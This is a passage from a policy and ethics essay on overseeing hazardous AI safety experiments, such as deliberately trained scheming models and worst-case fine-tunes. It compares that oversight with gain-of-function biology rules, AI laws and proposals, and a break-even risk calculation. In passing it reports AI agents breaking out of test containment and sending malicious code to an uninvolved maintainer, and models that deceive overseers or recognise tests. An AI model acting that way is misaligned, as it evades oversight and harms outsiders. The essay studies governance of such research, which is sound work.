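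The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model for about 2.1 million chip-hours. Even if every chip had performed 10^15 operations a second throughout, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. So the worst-case fine-tune would fall outside the law, as would the small misaligned model.

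The large scheming model would probably be covered. Developers must report certain cases of a model deceiving them to subvert their controls, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception makes sense, because otherwise researchers would have to report every successful experiment on deception. But it also means the state might not hear about the most hazardous kind of experiment until something goes wrong.

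New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Faster reporting helps contain the damage from an escape, but it comes too late to affect how researchers set up the experiment.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. If the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, they will examine only the hazardous experiments that the framework covers. An experiment can also begin and end between audits.

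The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. Developers can sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign commit to some risk assessment while a model is still in development and to protecting unreleased weights. But the Act exempts models built and used only for scientific research, which would normally include a model organism that never leaves the laboratory.

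OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Most of what protects the public from hazardous experiments is among those voluntary practices.

Britain has less law than any of these. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what is missing, including controls on internal deployment and training, enforceable containment, and a power to stop work. The AI Security Institute agrees that risks now arise during development, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers.

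None of these laws makes a developer get outside permission before it starts a hazardous experiment.

### A federal hazard scale

On November 17, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a system much closer to biology's. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The plan has no legal force.

Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

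Kelly models the scale on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The nuclear scheme sorts facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. Category 3 means significant harm only close to the source, Category 2 means harm across the site, and Category 1 means harm beyond the site. Analysts estimate what a release would do without safeguards, then decide what safeguards the facility needs.

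A grader using the nuclear method would first ask what a scheming model could do if it escaped. Asking this first would avoid the circularity in Anthropic's misalignment threshold, where containing a model lowers its grade.

The plan would also place federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

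Like the companies' tiers, the scale grades the model and has no separate step for an experiment that makes a model riskier. This is the main weakness of both for hazardous experiments, though the agencies could add such a step. The plan also doesn't specify whether an examiner could halt an experiment.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, is clearer about stopping work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider it the strongest. Government evaluators inside companies would test models before internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt work.

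| | US biology | AI developers now | Kelly's framework | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the general standard? | CDC and NIH | Each developer | Federal agencies | The government |
| Who grades a particular experiment? | Researcher, then biosafety committee | Developer | Not specified | No separate grading; evaluators test models before deployment |
| Who checks? | Committee and federal inspectors | Developer, with some invited outsiders | Federal examiners inside the company | Government evaluators inside the company |
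| Who outside can stop the work? | Select Agent Program, for listed agents | Nobody routinely | Not specified | Commerce Secretary |

Even the SAFE AI Act might miss some hazardous experiments. Testing before internal deployment works for models that developers are about to give to their staff, but a researcher who trains a model to deceive and studies it in a sealed cluster might never deploy it in that sense.

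### Objections to outside control

One objection is that the government doesn't know enough. The best AI engineers mostly work for the companies, which pay far more than a federal agency can, and the methods change within months. In the document, Kelly responds to doubts that the government can do this mainly by appealing to courage, which is a weak argument.

A better reply is that an examiner doesn't have to be able to build a frontier model to check whether a test network is really closed, whether two people approved a copy of the weights, or whether the automatic shutdown works. Several of the failures of 2026 involved controls like these. The national laboratories also know more about nuclear weapons than any AI company does, and companies need that knowledge to judge some of the hazards. But expertise in government doesn't prevent every mistake. AISI has some of the most experienced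 testers anywhere, and it still left internet access open in July.

Regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates, is a more serious worry. It can happen when the rules are written, because large companies can afford requirements that would ruin smaller competitors. Companies are already trying to shape the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

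The proposals may still be good, and companies that have just had serious incidents know things that lawmakers need to know. Tying the rules to the hazard of the experiment would limit the harm to competition, since a small company doing low-risk work would face few requirements.

Capture can also happen later, when examiners get used to seeing things from the company's side. Kelly's plan draws on nuclear power plants and banks, and both have had this problem. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but they let the plant run until the following February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

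When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, federal supervisors had 31 unresolved findings on record. They had seen many of the bank's problems but hadn't forced it to fix them. So placing examiners inside AI companies probably isn't enough. The examiners should rotate between companies and publish what they can, and certain findings should stop the work automatically, so that stopping doesn't depend on an examiner's willingness to order it.

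Outside control can also create hazards. An examiner with full access to a dangerous model is one more person who could steal it or whom it could manipulate. The select agent program addresses the risk of theft by vetting everyone who has access. To limit manipulation by a scheming model, examiners could do most of their work from logs and network tests, without talking to it.

Delay is a harder objection to answer. New models arrive every few weeks, and a committee that meets once a month could hold up the safety tests a developer needs to find out whether its latest model is dangerous. A partial solution, borrowed from biology, is to require prior approval only for the experiments that need it.

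### Matching the authority to the experiment

On the illustrative ladder, a level 1 experiment such as the small misaligned model would need at most a notice to a local committee. Level 2 work could start once the committee approved it. The committee should include people from outside the company, and the researchers running the experiment shouldn't vote on it.

The worst-case fine-tune and a serious cyber test, both at level 3, would also need a registered site that outside inspectors had checked. The committee would have to decide on the fine-tune before training begins. The developer could get a standard set-up for the cyber test approved once and reuse it with each new model, as long as someone retests the network and the shutdown each time. This would avoid most of the delay.

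The large scheming model would need approval from an outside body before training and at each planned stage. That body should also decide whether work can restart after an accident, when the researchers would be under pressure to finish.

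## The argument for contained inquiry, premise by premise

An outside body that can refuse a hazardous experiment also needs to know when to approve one. The main argument for approving some of them has five premises:

1. Some decisions about AI need knowledge that only a hazardous experiment can give.
2. Choosing not to get that knowledge leaves other people at risk, and it doesn't excuse the developer if something goes wrong.
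3. Uncontained experiments impose risk on people who haven't agreed to it.
4. Some containment level makes the experiment less risky than ignorance while leaving it informative.
5. No safer experiment would give the same knowledge.

If all five are true of an experiment, then running it at that containment level is permissible, and perhaps required.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models from human feedback, made a shorter version of this argument in a forum discussion. A critic had pointed out that people use the same arguments to defend gain-of-function research on viruses. Christiano answered that many experiments on misaligned models can't leak anything dangerous. For example, researchers can train a weak model under a weak overseer and watch what happens when the model tries to overpower the overseer.

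Christiano accepted that other work carries real risk, such as fine-tuning a model to find out how close it is to a dangerous ability. As with research on viruses, the question is then whether the benefits outweigh the risks. He thought researchers could probably do this work at fairly low risk, and that it would be very bad if AI systems were capable of causing a catastrophe and nobody had checked.

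But Christiano also expected researchers to underestimate the risks of their own work, which was a reason for outside oversight. He thought this would happen partly because researchers are attached to their work and partly because the least worried people are the ones who choose to do it. If ten laboratories consider the same experiment and nine decide it's too dangerous, the tenth still runs it. So even if laboratories judge risks correctly on average, the experiments that happen will tend to be ones whose risk somebody underestimated.

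### Why being in the middle proves nothing

Contained inquiry is not justified by falling between doing anything and doing nothing, though that is partly why it sounds reasonable. What counts as the middle depends on which options someone puts at the ends. A laboratory that wanted to run the large scheming model on its ordinary office network could also call its plan moderate, since it would be safer than letting the public use the model.

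A compromise can also be worse than both extremes. Suppose a sandbox is so artificial that the model recognises the test, but so insecure that the model can get out. The researchers would learn almost as little as if they had abstained, and the public would bear most of the risk of full inquiry. Sometimes one of the extremes is right, as full inquiry seems to be for the small misaligned model.

Appealing to precaution doesn't settle the question either. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, considers cases where running an experiment and not running it both carry an uncertain chance of catastrophe. The precautionary principle would then require both running the experiment and not running it, so the premises still seem to need checking.

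### What only a hazardous experiment can show

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that standard test scores are typically lower bounds on what a model can do. So if a developer's decision depends on what a determined user could get the model to do, the developer has to try to get the model to do those things.

Ordinary tests are even less useful against deception, because a model could learn to look safe in them while pursuing some other aim, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns. Researchers therefore want models they know are deceptive.

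*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* extends this to an "ascension kit", a term from the video game NetHack. In AI, the kit would be a set of abilities that lets a model disempower humans. Anyone who builds a detector for such a kit needs at least some of its parts to test the detector on.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* adds that trying to produce deceptive models is useful whether or not it succeeds. If researchers try hard and struggle, alignment is probably easier than they feared. If they succeed easily, they have learned that the problem is common, and they have models to test solutions on. This seems mostly right, although a failed attempt might just mean that the researchers weren't very good at producing such models.

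Knowledge doesn't always change what people do. Supporters of the bird flu experiments argued that the results would help officials spot dangerous strains in nature. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, replied with the example of H7N9, another bird flu. Most live bird markets in China stayed open even though virus samples from human patients had already spread through the air between ferrets, a much stronger warning than genetic similarity to an engineered virus could be.

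An AI developer could similarly run the experiment, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, perhaps because a competitor was about to release one. The public would then have borne the risk of the experiment for nothing. The developer could partly prevent this by writing down beforehand which result would change which decision, and showing this to whoever approves the experiment. If no realistic result would change any decision, premise 1 is false for that experiment.

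A developer can also sometimes avoid needing the knowledge. OpenAI only had to know how dangerous a malicious version of gpt-oss would be because it planned to publish the weights, and it could have kept them private. This option helps less with deception, because developers already rely on their models for research and coding, and have to decide how far to trust them whether or not they release anything new.

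### Whether not looking is an excuse

Suppose John presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses this case to explain when ignorance excuses people. Normally John wouldn't be to blame, because he didn't know what the button did. But suppose he had thrown away the instructions without reading them, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think he would then be to blame for his ignorance, and that it wouldn't fully excuse him, though a few disagree.

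The philosopher Holly Smith calls throwing away the instructions a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong. Publishing a powerful model's weights after deciding not to try the worst-case fine-tune looks a lot like John's case.

Some philosophers set a stricter standard, on which people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knowingly brought it about. A developer that discusses an experiment and cancels it because it suspects the result would be bad could be to blame even by this standard, but one that never thought of the experiment would have an excuse. That excuse seems right for emergent misalignment, which researchers found by accident.

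Criminal law has a similar idea, called wilful ignorance. *Knowledge by any other name* (Child, 2021) gives the example of someone who buys a new laptop very cheaply from a friend who has dealt in stolen goods, and who avoids asking where it came from. Courts can treat this buyer as having known that the laptop was stolen. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2017) argues that many courts apply this idea too broadly, and bases a narrower version on a duty to investigate within reason.

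*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) distinguishes three failings in organisations that use AI, and they apply fairly well to developers. A developer that avoids a test because it would reveal the truth is wilfully blind. One that relies on refusal rates, despite clear evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, is reckless. One that has no process for considering such tests is negligent. These are moral comparisons, and a court might not find the developer guilty of anything.

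The most serious problem for premise 2 is that other considerations can outweigh the duty to investigate. Child explains that on Sarch's account, this can happen, for example, when investigating would be unduly harmful or costly. Asking about a laptop doesn't hurt anyone, but building a large scheming model might. So a developer could honestly say that it didn't investigate because doing so was too dangerous.

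This excuse gets weaker as containment gets better, so premise 2 partly depends on premise 4. It also covers only the decision not to look, since a developer that finds an experiment too dangerous to run can still hold back the model in question. Sarch discusses a US case in which a driver argued that she hadn't checked her car for drugs because it was unsafe to do so on the highway, and the court rejected her argument. Sarch points out that there is nearly always some pressure against investigating, so if any risk or burden were enough of an excuse, hardly anyone would count as wilfully ignorant.

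Wilful ignorance also requires that the person goes on to act. A university researcher who has no model to release and declines to build a schemer does nothing wrong by remaining ignorant. The argument therefore makes contained inquiry a duty, at most, for developers who intend to go ahead with a model, and they can also meet it by not going ahead. For everyone else, it shows only that the experiment is permissible.

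### Risk without consent

In AISI's July test, an open-source maintainer who had never agreed to take part in an experiment had to reject malicious code from an AI agent. Premise 3 seems obviously true of cases like this.

But people impose risks on each other all the time. Selgelid cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of driving down a street, which puts the residents at some risk without their consent. If this were always wrong, ordinary life would be impossible. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person who bears it. Selgelid finds this too strict, since large benefits can sometimes make up for a little unfairness, and prefers to treat the risk as more acceptable the fairer the system is.

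Hazardous AI experiments meet this standard only moderately well. AI developers and open-source maintainers are mostly different people, whereas drivers and residents are mostly the same people at different times of day. The developer gets the knowledge and any commercial advantage from it, while the maintainer has to deal with the attack. But everyone benefits if the experiment prevents a disaster.

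Asking everyone affected for permission wouldn't work. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that informed consent suits medical trials because their risks mostly fall on identifiable patients. When a technology's risks are collective, requiring consent would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society. People also can't give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about yet. Van de Poel instead proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with protections for the people affected.

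Containment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a contained experiment still exposes people to some risk they never accepted. Premise 3 therefore supports choosing contained inquiry over full inquiry when the risk is large, and having someone other than the developer approve the contained version. The premise hardly matters when the risk is tiny, as with the small misaligned model.

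Consent is relevant to publication too. Selgelid reports the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's view that scientists bear some responsibility for harms they foresee and make possible, even when someone else causes them. A laboratory that publishes full instructions for building a dangerous model can't put all the blame on whoever uses them.

### Whether any containment is good enough

Premise 4 requires containment strict enough to make the experiment safer than remaining ignorant, but loose enough for the experiment to answer its question. The break-outs of 2026 cast doubt on whether containment is strict enough, and the results may not be informative because some models recognise tests.

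In 2023 researchers had a simpler answer. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* considers the objection that a model built to deceive might itself cause a catastrophe, and replies that the models of the time were too weak to do serious harm. It supports this with several points:

- The best models still failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help.
- Researchers would only fine-tune existing models, which the proposal didn't expect to add much ability.
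- They wouldn't release the results to the public.
- Starting early, with the smallest models that showed the failure, would keep the risk as low as possible.

The claim that models are too weak to cause trouble is no longer true of the best ones. The proposal named breaking out of a data centre as one of the few ways an unreleased model could do harm, and the break-out by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came close to this. It doesn't prove that the agents could also have survived independently, which is a different ability.

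Fine-tuning still seems to add little ability. For example, OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss. But this is reassuring only if the original model is weak, because a strong model is still strong after researchers train it to deceive. Keeping the model private still helps against casual misuse, but much less against theft or escape.

The advice to use small models is as good as it was in 2023. But researchers used to be able to study the best models available fairly safely, and now they have to choose between a weak model and a realistic one. So the 2023 answer still works for levels 1 and 2 of the illustrative ladder but not for the large scheming model. The proposal recommended revisiting the objections once the research had made some progress.

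Critics of the bird flu research said that results in ferrets might not apply to humans. Selgelid reports that two defenders of the research, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, answered that this would be a reason to doubt the risks as well as the benefits. If the results don't apply to humans, a virus that spreads between ferrets may not threaten humans much.

This reply works less well for AI. If researchers train a capable model to scheme by giving it explicit instructions, the result may reveal very little about how scheming would arise by accident, but the model could still do a lot of damage if it escaped. Premise 4 therefore has to be checked separately for each experiment, and for some it is probably false at every containment level.

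### Whether a safer experiment would do

Lipsitch and Galvani take their main test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment give useful results that no other method could provide, and that its risks never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. It protects study participants, but Lipsitch and Galvani think its principles apply even more strongly to research that puts the whole public at risk.

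US rules on bird flu experiments already required researchers to show that no safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani want researchers to show that no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. This is much harder to show because a universal flu vaccine, for instance, could protect people without anyone knowing which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals.

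Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises a later US framework for a similar reason, arguing that it overlooks how different experiments can promote the same values. The criticism also applies to premise 5 as it stands. Almost any experiment is the only way to learn exactly what it would show, so "the same knowledge" is too easy a standard to meet. A better premise is that no safer work would serve the decision equally well.

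That version is harder to satisfy, because there are usually alternatives. For flu, Lipsitch and Galvani suggest computer models of viral proteins, experiments on a single protein instead of a whole virus, viruses that can't replicate, and seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. AI researchers have similar options, including smaller models, models that lack dangerous abilities, and experiments on one component of scheming at a time.

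Another option is interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings directly. In 2023, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* judged that interpretability was at least several years from being able to detect deception. It also noted that researchers would want model organisms to check whether interpretability tools worked, so interpretability can't completely replace model organisms.

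The best defence of premise 5 is that some properties appear only in the whole system. Lipsitch and Galvani admit that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually take experiments on intact viruses, since transmission depends on many parts of the virus working together. Scheming may be similar, since its ingredients might interact in ways that nobody could predict from studying them separately. This would justify eventually building a complete schemer, but only after work on the parts.

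Researchers don't have to choose a safer experiment if it is a worse one. Selgelid holds that a safer study is preferable when it would be equally beneficial, but allows for a riskier one that would achieve more. Lipsitch and Galvani add that the extra risk has to bring extra benefit. So when an approval body weighs a hazardous experiment, it should count as benefits only what safer work would not have shown.

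### Three ethical tests

Lipsitch and Galvani's demand for safer alternatives is one way to judge the four test cases, and Selgelid and van de Poel offer two broader ways.

Selgelid argues that risky research is more acceptable the more fully it satisfies eight principles: the question is important, the benefits outweigh the risks, the risks are as low as possible, the risks are manageable, the benefits and burdens are shared fairly, decisions are made democratically, the evidence is good, and other countries accept the research. None of these is a strict requirement, and doing very well on one can sometimes make up for doing badly on another. Selgelid admits that the principles won't give a clear answer for research in the middle of the range.

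Van de Poel regards introducing a new technology into society as a kind of experiment on the public, and lists 16 conditions for doing it. They include monitoring the risks, being able to stop, containing harm as far as is reasonable, scaling up gradually, getting democratic approval, letting people withdraw, and compensating for irreversible harm. The conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so they aren't a checklist. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has already applied them to AI at work.

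Van de Poel's first condition is that people use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests, before introducing the technology. If releasing a model is the real experiment on society, a contained test is one of the things that should come before it, which gives some support to premise 2. But a test that can escape the laboratory also exposes society to risk, so it should meet the other conditions too.

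| Test case | Selgelid's principles | Van de Poel's conditions | Lipsitch and Galvani's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small misaligned model | Does well, because the risks are small | Nobody can recall published weights, but they do little harm | Passes, and is often the safer alternative to something else |
| Worst-case fine-tune | Important question, with manageable risks while the weights stay secure | Good fit as a test before release | Passes if the developer has good reason to publish the weights |
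| Cyber test with safeguards off | Important question, but outsiders bear much of the risk | The July tests did badly on containment and monitoring | Passes offline; live internet access needs its own justification |
| Large scheming model | Important question, but the risks may be unmanageable | Acceptable only after gradual scaling up, and some harm might be irreversible | Fails until researchers have tried smaller models |

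The tests give more consistent results than one might expect. The small misaligned model does well on all of them, while the large scheming model does badly, mostly because researchers could answer many of the same questions with smaller models.

Democratic approval is a problem for every case except the small misaligned model, because no outside body currently has to approve a hazardous AI experiment before it starts. Biology has struggled with this too. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) explains that a US order of May 2025 paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave institutions' own biosafety committees a central role in identifying it. An earlier federal review had used a multidisciplinary board that included a bioethicist. The paper proposes a layered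 review of how serious the consequences for society might be. AI developers could use something similar, although a company's own committee would still need outside members because of the bias that Christiano described.

### A break-even calculation

Premise 4 compares the risk of an experiment with the risk of ignorance, so it helps to put both in the same terms. The expected cost of the experiment is the chance that containment fails multiplied by the harm this would do. The expected benefit is the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the chance that knowing about it prevents the harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. Setting the two equal gives the break-even failure rate:

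break-even failure rate = (chance the danger is real × chance that knowing prevents it × harm prevented) ÷ harm from a containment failure

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's next model will secretly scheme against it, and that the scheming would cause $100 billion in damage. If the developer builds a large scheming model to study, there is a 10% chance that the results will prevent the damage. The expected benefit is 5% × 10% × $100 billion, or $500 million. Suppose an escape by the experimental model would also cause $100 billion in damage. Running the experiment is better than not running it only if the chance of an escape is below 0.5%, or one in 200.

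The least certain input is probably the chance that knowing prevents the harm. Changing only that gives the following:

| Chance that knowing prevents the harm | Expected benefit | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.5 billion | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| 10% | $500 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 2% | $100 million | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The bottom row could easily be correct even if the experiment has a 10% chance of leading to a solution. If experiments on small models would have given an 8% chance anyway, the large model adds only 2 percentage points.

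These rates are for the whole project. If it involves 1,000 independent runs, a total limit of 0.5% allows a failure rate of about one in 200,000 per run. No laboratory could show this rate from its record, because it would need roughly 600,000 comparable runs without a failure. With ten runs, the limit is about one in 2,000 per run, so planning fewer runs is one of the easier ways to make such an experiment defensible.

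The result is very different for the worst-case fine-tune. Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights unless a test shows they are dangerous. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would cause $100 billion in damage, and so would theft of the fine-tuned copy. If it isn't dangerous, neither would do much harm. The 5% chance that the danger is real now applies to both the damage the test could prevent and the damage theft could cause, so it cancels out. If holding the model back would prevent the damage half the time, the break-even chance of theft is 50%.

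This is a much weaker requirement than 0.5%, because the developer was about to release the model to everyone anyway. With the scheming model, researchers create a danger that might not otherwise have existed.

A break-even rate is a limit, and developers shouldn't treat it as a target, because it shows only when running an experiment is better than not running it. A developer that could cheaply reduce the chance of theft from 40% to 1% has no excuse for not doing so, because the extra risk falls on other people and nobody learns anything from it.

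Taking the numbers very literally would also be a mistake. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends numerical estimates partly because they show how uncertain the overall risk is and which premises experts disagree about. Selgelid warns that even accurate numbers wouldn't settle how to weigh different values or how cautious to be. The contractor for the US government's assessment of gain-of-function research planned to assess the benefits qualitatively because there wasn't enough data to quantify them.

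The formula also makes experiments on scheming look better than they are. It treats the chance that the danger is real and the chance that containment fails as independent, but both are higher if models are good at scheming. The experiment is most valuable when the model is most likely to escape. A laboratory should therefore use the failure rate it would expect if its worst suspicions about the model were correct.

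## Experiments that no level of containment would justify

For some experiments, the break-even failure rate may be lower than any laboratory could achieve. The remaining option is abstention, which means considering a particular experiment, deciding not to run it at any containment level, and making no plans to run it later. New evidence can still change the decision, but the people who want to run the experiment have to produce that evidence.

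Delay differs from abstention because a laboratory that waits six months for a better sandbox still intends to run the experiment. A moratorium is a pause across a whole field or country, usually with conditions for ending it. Either can turn into abstention in practice if nobody ever meets the conditions.

Abstention can also look like wilful blindness because both leave the developer ignorant, but they differ in what the developer does next. Suppose a company decides it is too dangerous to find out whether its new model could learn to design weapons. The company has abstained responsibly if it keeps the model locked up because it doesn't know, but it is wilfully blind if it publishes the weights anyway, like a laptop buyer who avoids asking where the laptop came from.

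### What Asilomar put off

Berg and colleagues listed three kinds of experiment that researchers should not do with the containment available in 1975. These were copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose new DNA could make harmful products.

The main reason was that nobody knew much about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, or whether the new DNA would help them. Berg and colleagues also accepted that strict physical containment could reduce the chance of spread but not eliminate it. They asked for research on these questions and suggested annual meetings to reassess the risks.

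This was a temporary halt that better knowledge or weaker host bacteria could end. NIH prohibited similar experiments in its 1976 guidelines, then relaxed the prohibitions over the following years as researchers gained experience and the feared disasters didn't happen. Defenders of hazardous research can fairly cite this as a case where the early fears were too strong. But the restrictions delayed only a small set of experiments by a few years, which seems reasonable given how little anyone knew.

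### Making bird flu more contagious

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. The ferret experiments showed that this could change. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that as few as five mutations let the virus spread through the air between ferrets.

In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. They ended the pause after a year, although they said only some countries had met its aims.

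Fouchier and García-Sastre defended the decision in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, arguing that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. Several months earlier, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, had called the experiments essential for pandemic preparedness.

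US funding rules issued in 2013 turned this defence into a requirement. The government would pay for such an experiment only if the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the rules' seven criteria. Studying a pathogen that would never arise naturally protects hardly anyone, and the pathogen could cause a pandemic only by escaping the laboratory that made it.

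The 2014 pause on new funding was a moratorium that would last until the government had held a broad debate and adopted a new policy, though agencies could exempt urgently needed work. Two groups of scientists had already taken opposite sides. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and compared the work with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret experiments, answered that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its risks and benefits are hard to weigh because results are often unexpected. That is true, but it also makes it hard to support the claim that the benefits are larger.

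The government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, found in a draft of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but that some studies should not be done at all because their benefits don't justify their risks.

The 2017 policy kept a version of No Blue Sky, requiring that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Over the next seven years, the health department reviewed only four proposals under it. It approved two with changes, funded just the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in one survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks that either these respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of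 the work. If the policy was missing most of the work, even a strict prohibition would have missed most of it.

A new policy, published in 2024, dropped No Blue Sky, which Epstein considers a serious omission. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The day before, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which called for suspending federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research and replacing the policy within 120 days.

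The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, and the administration released it eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance" and bans federal funding for it. The ban covers work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to make an agent deadlier, more contagious or resistant to treatment, or to bring back an extinct one.

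Research that might cross this line goes to an independent review panel. The researchers need a plan showing how they will avoid the dangerous work. Under the policy, a plan to do that work more safely doesn't qualify, because a better laboratory doesn't make a prohibited experiment acceptable.

But the ban is not absolute. A footnote calls for weighing any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, and the US government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The 2025 suspension remains in force until federal agencies issue their own guidance, due by mid-January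 2027, and set up the reviews.

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Supporters of the research have long argued that viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them, so it is better to anticipate mutations and prepare vaccines. Opponents reply that the work hasn't led to countermeasures and that computer modelling could work just as well.

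The supporters' argument is much better for a mutation that might soon happen in nature than for one that almost certainly won't. The 2026 definition doesn't distinguish between the two, which seems like a mistake.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution couldn't produce one, because every molecule would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually build one from scratch.

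In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The group included researchers who had hoped to create them, and most of its members had started out sceptical that the risks were serious. They estimated that the ability to build mirror life was at least a decade away.

Their main worry is that immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that help the body recognise an invader, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to eat it. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out that it would spread like an invasive species and kill a substantial fraction of plant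 and animal species, including humans.

They also considered containment and rejected it. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, like the weakened hosts from Asilomar. But evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and high-containment laboratories have accidents. Even if the safeguard held, someone else could remove it fairly easily or copy the method to build a version without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could distribute them across the world's ecosystems.

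The benefits looked small in comparison. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell. Adamala and Glass had both begun work towards a mirror cell, but they concluded in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that creating mirror bacteria isn't worth the risk.

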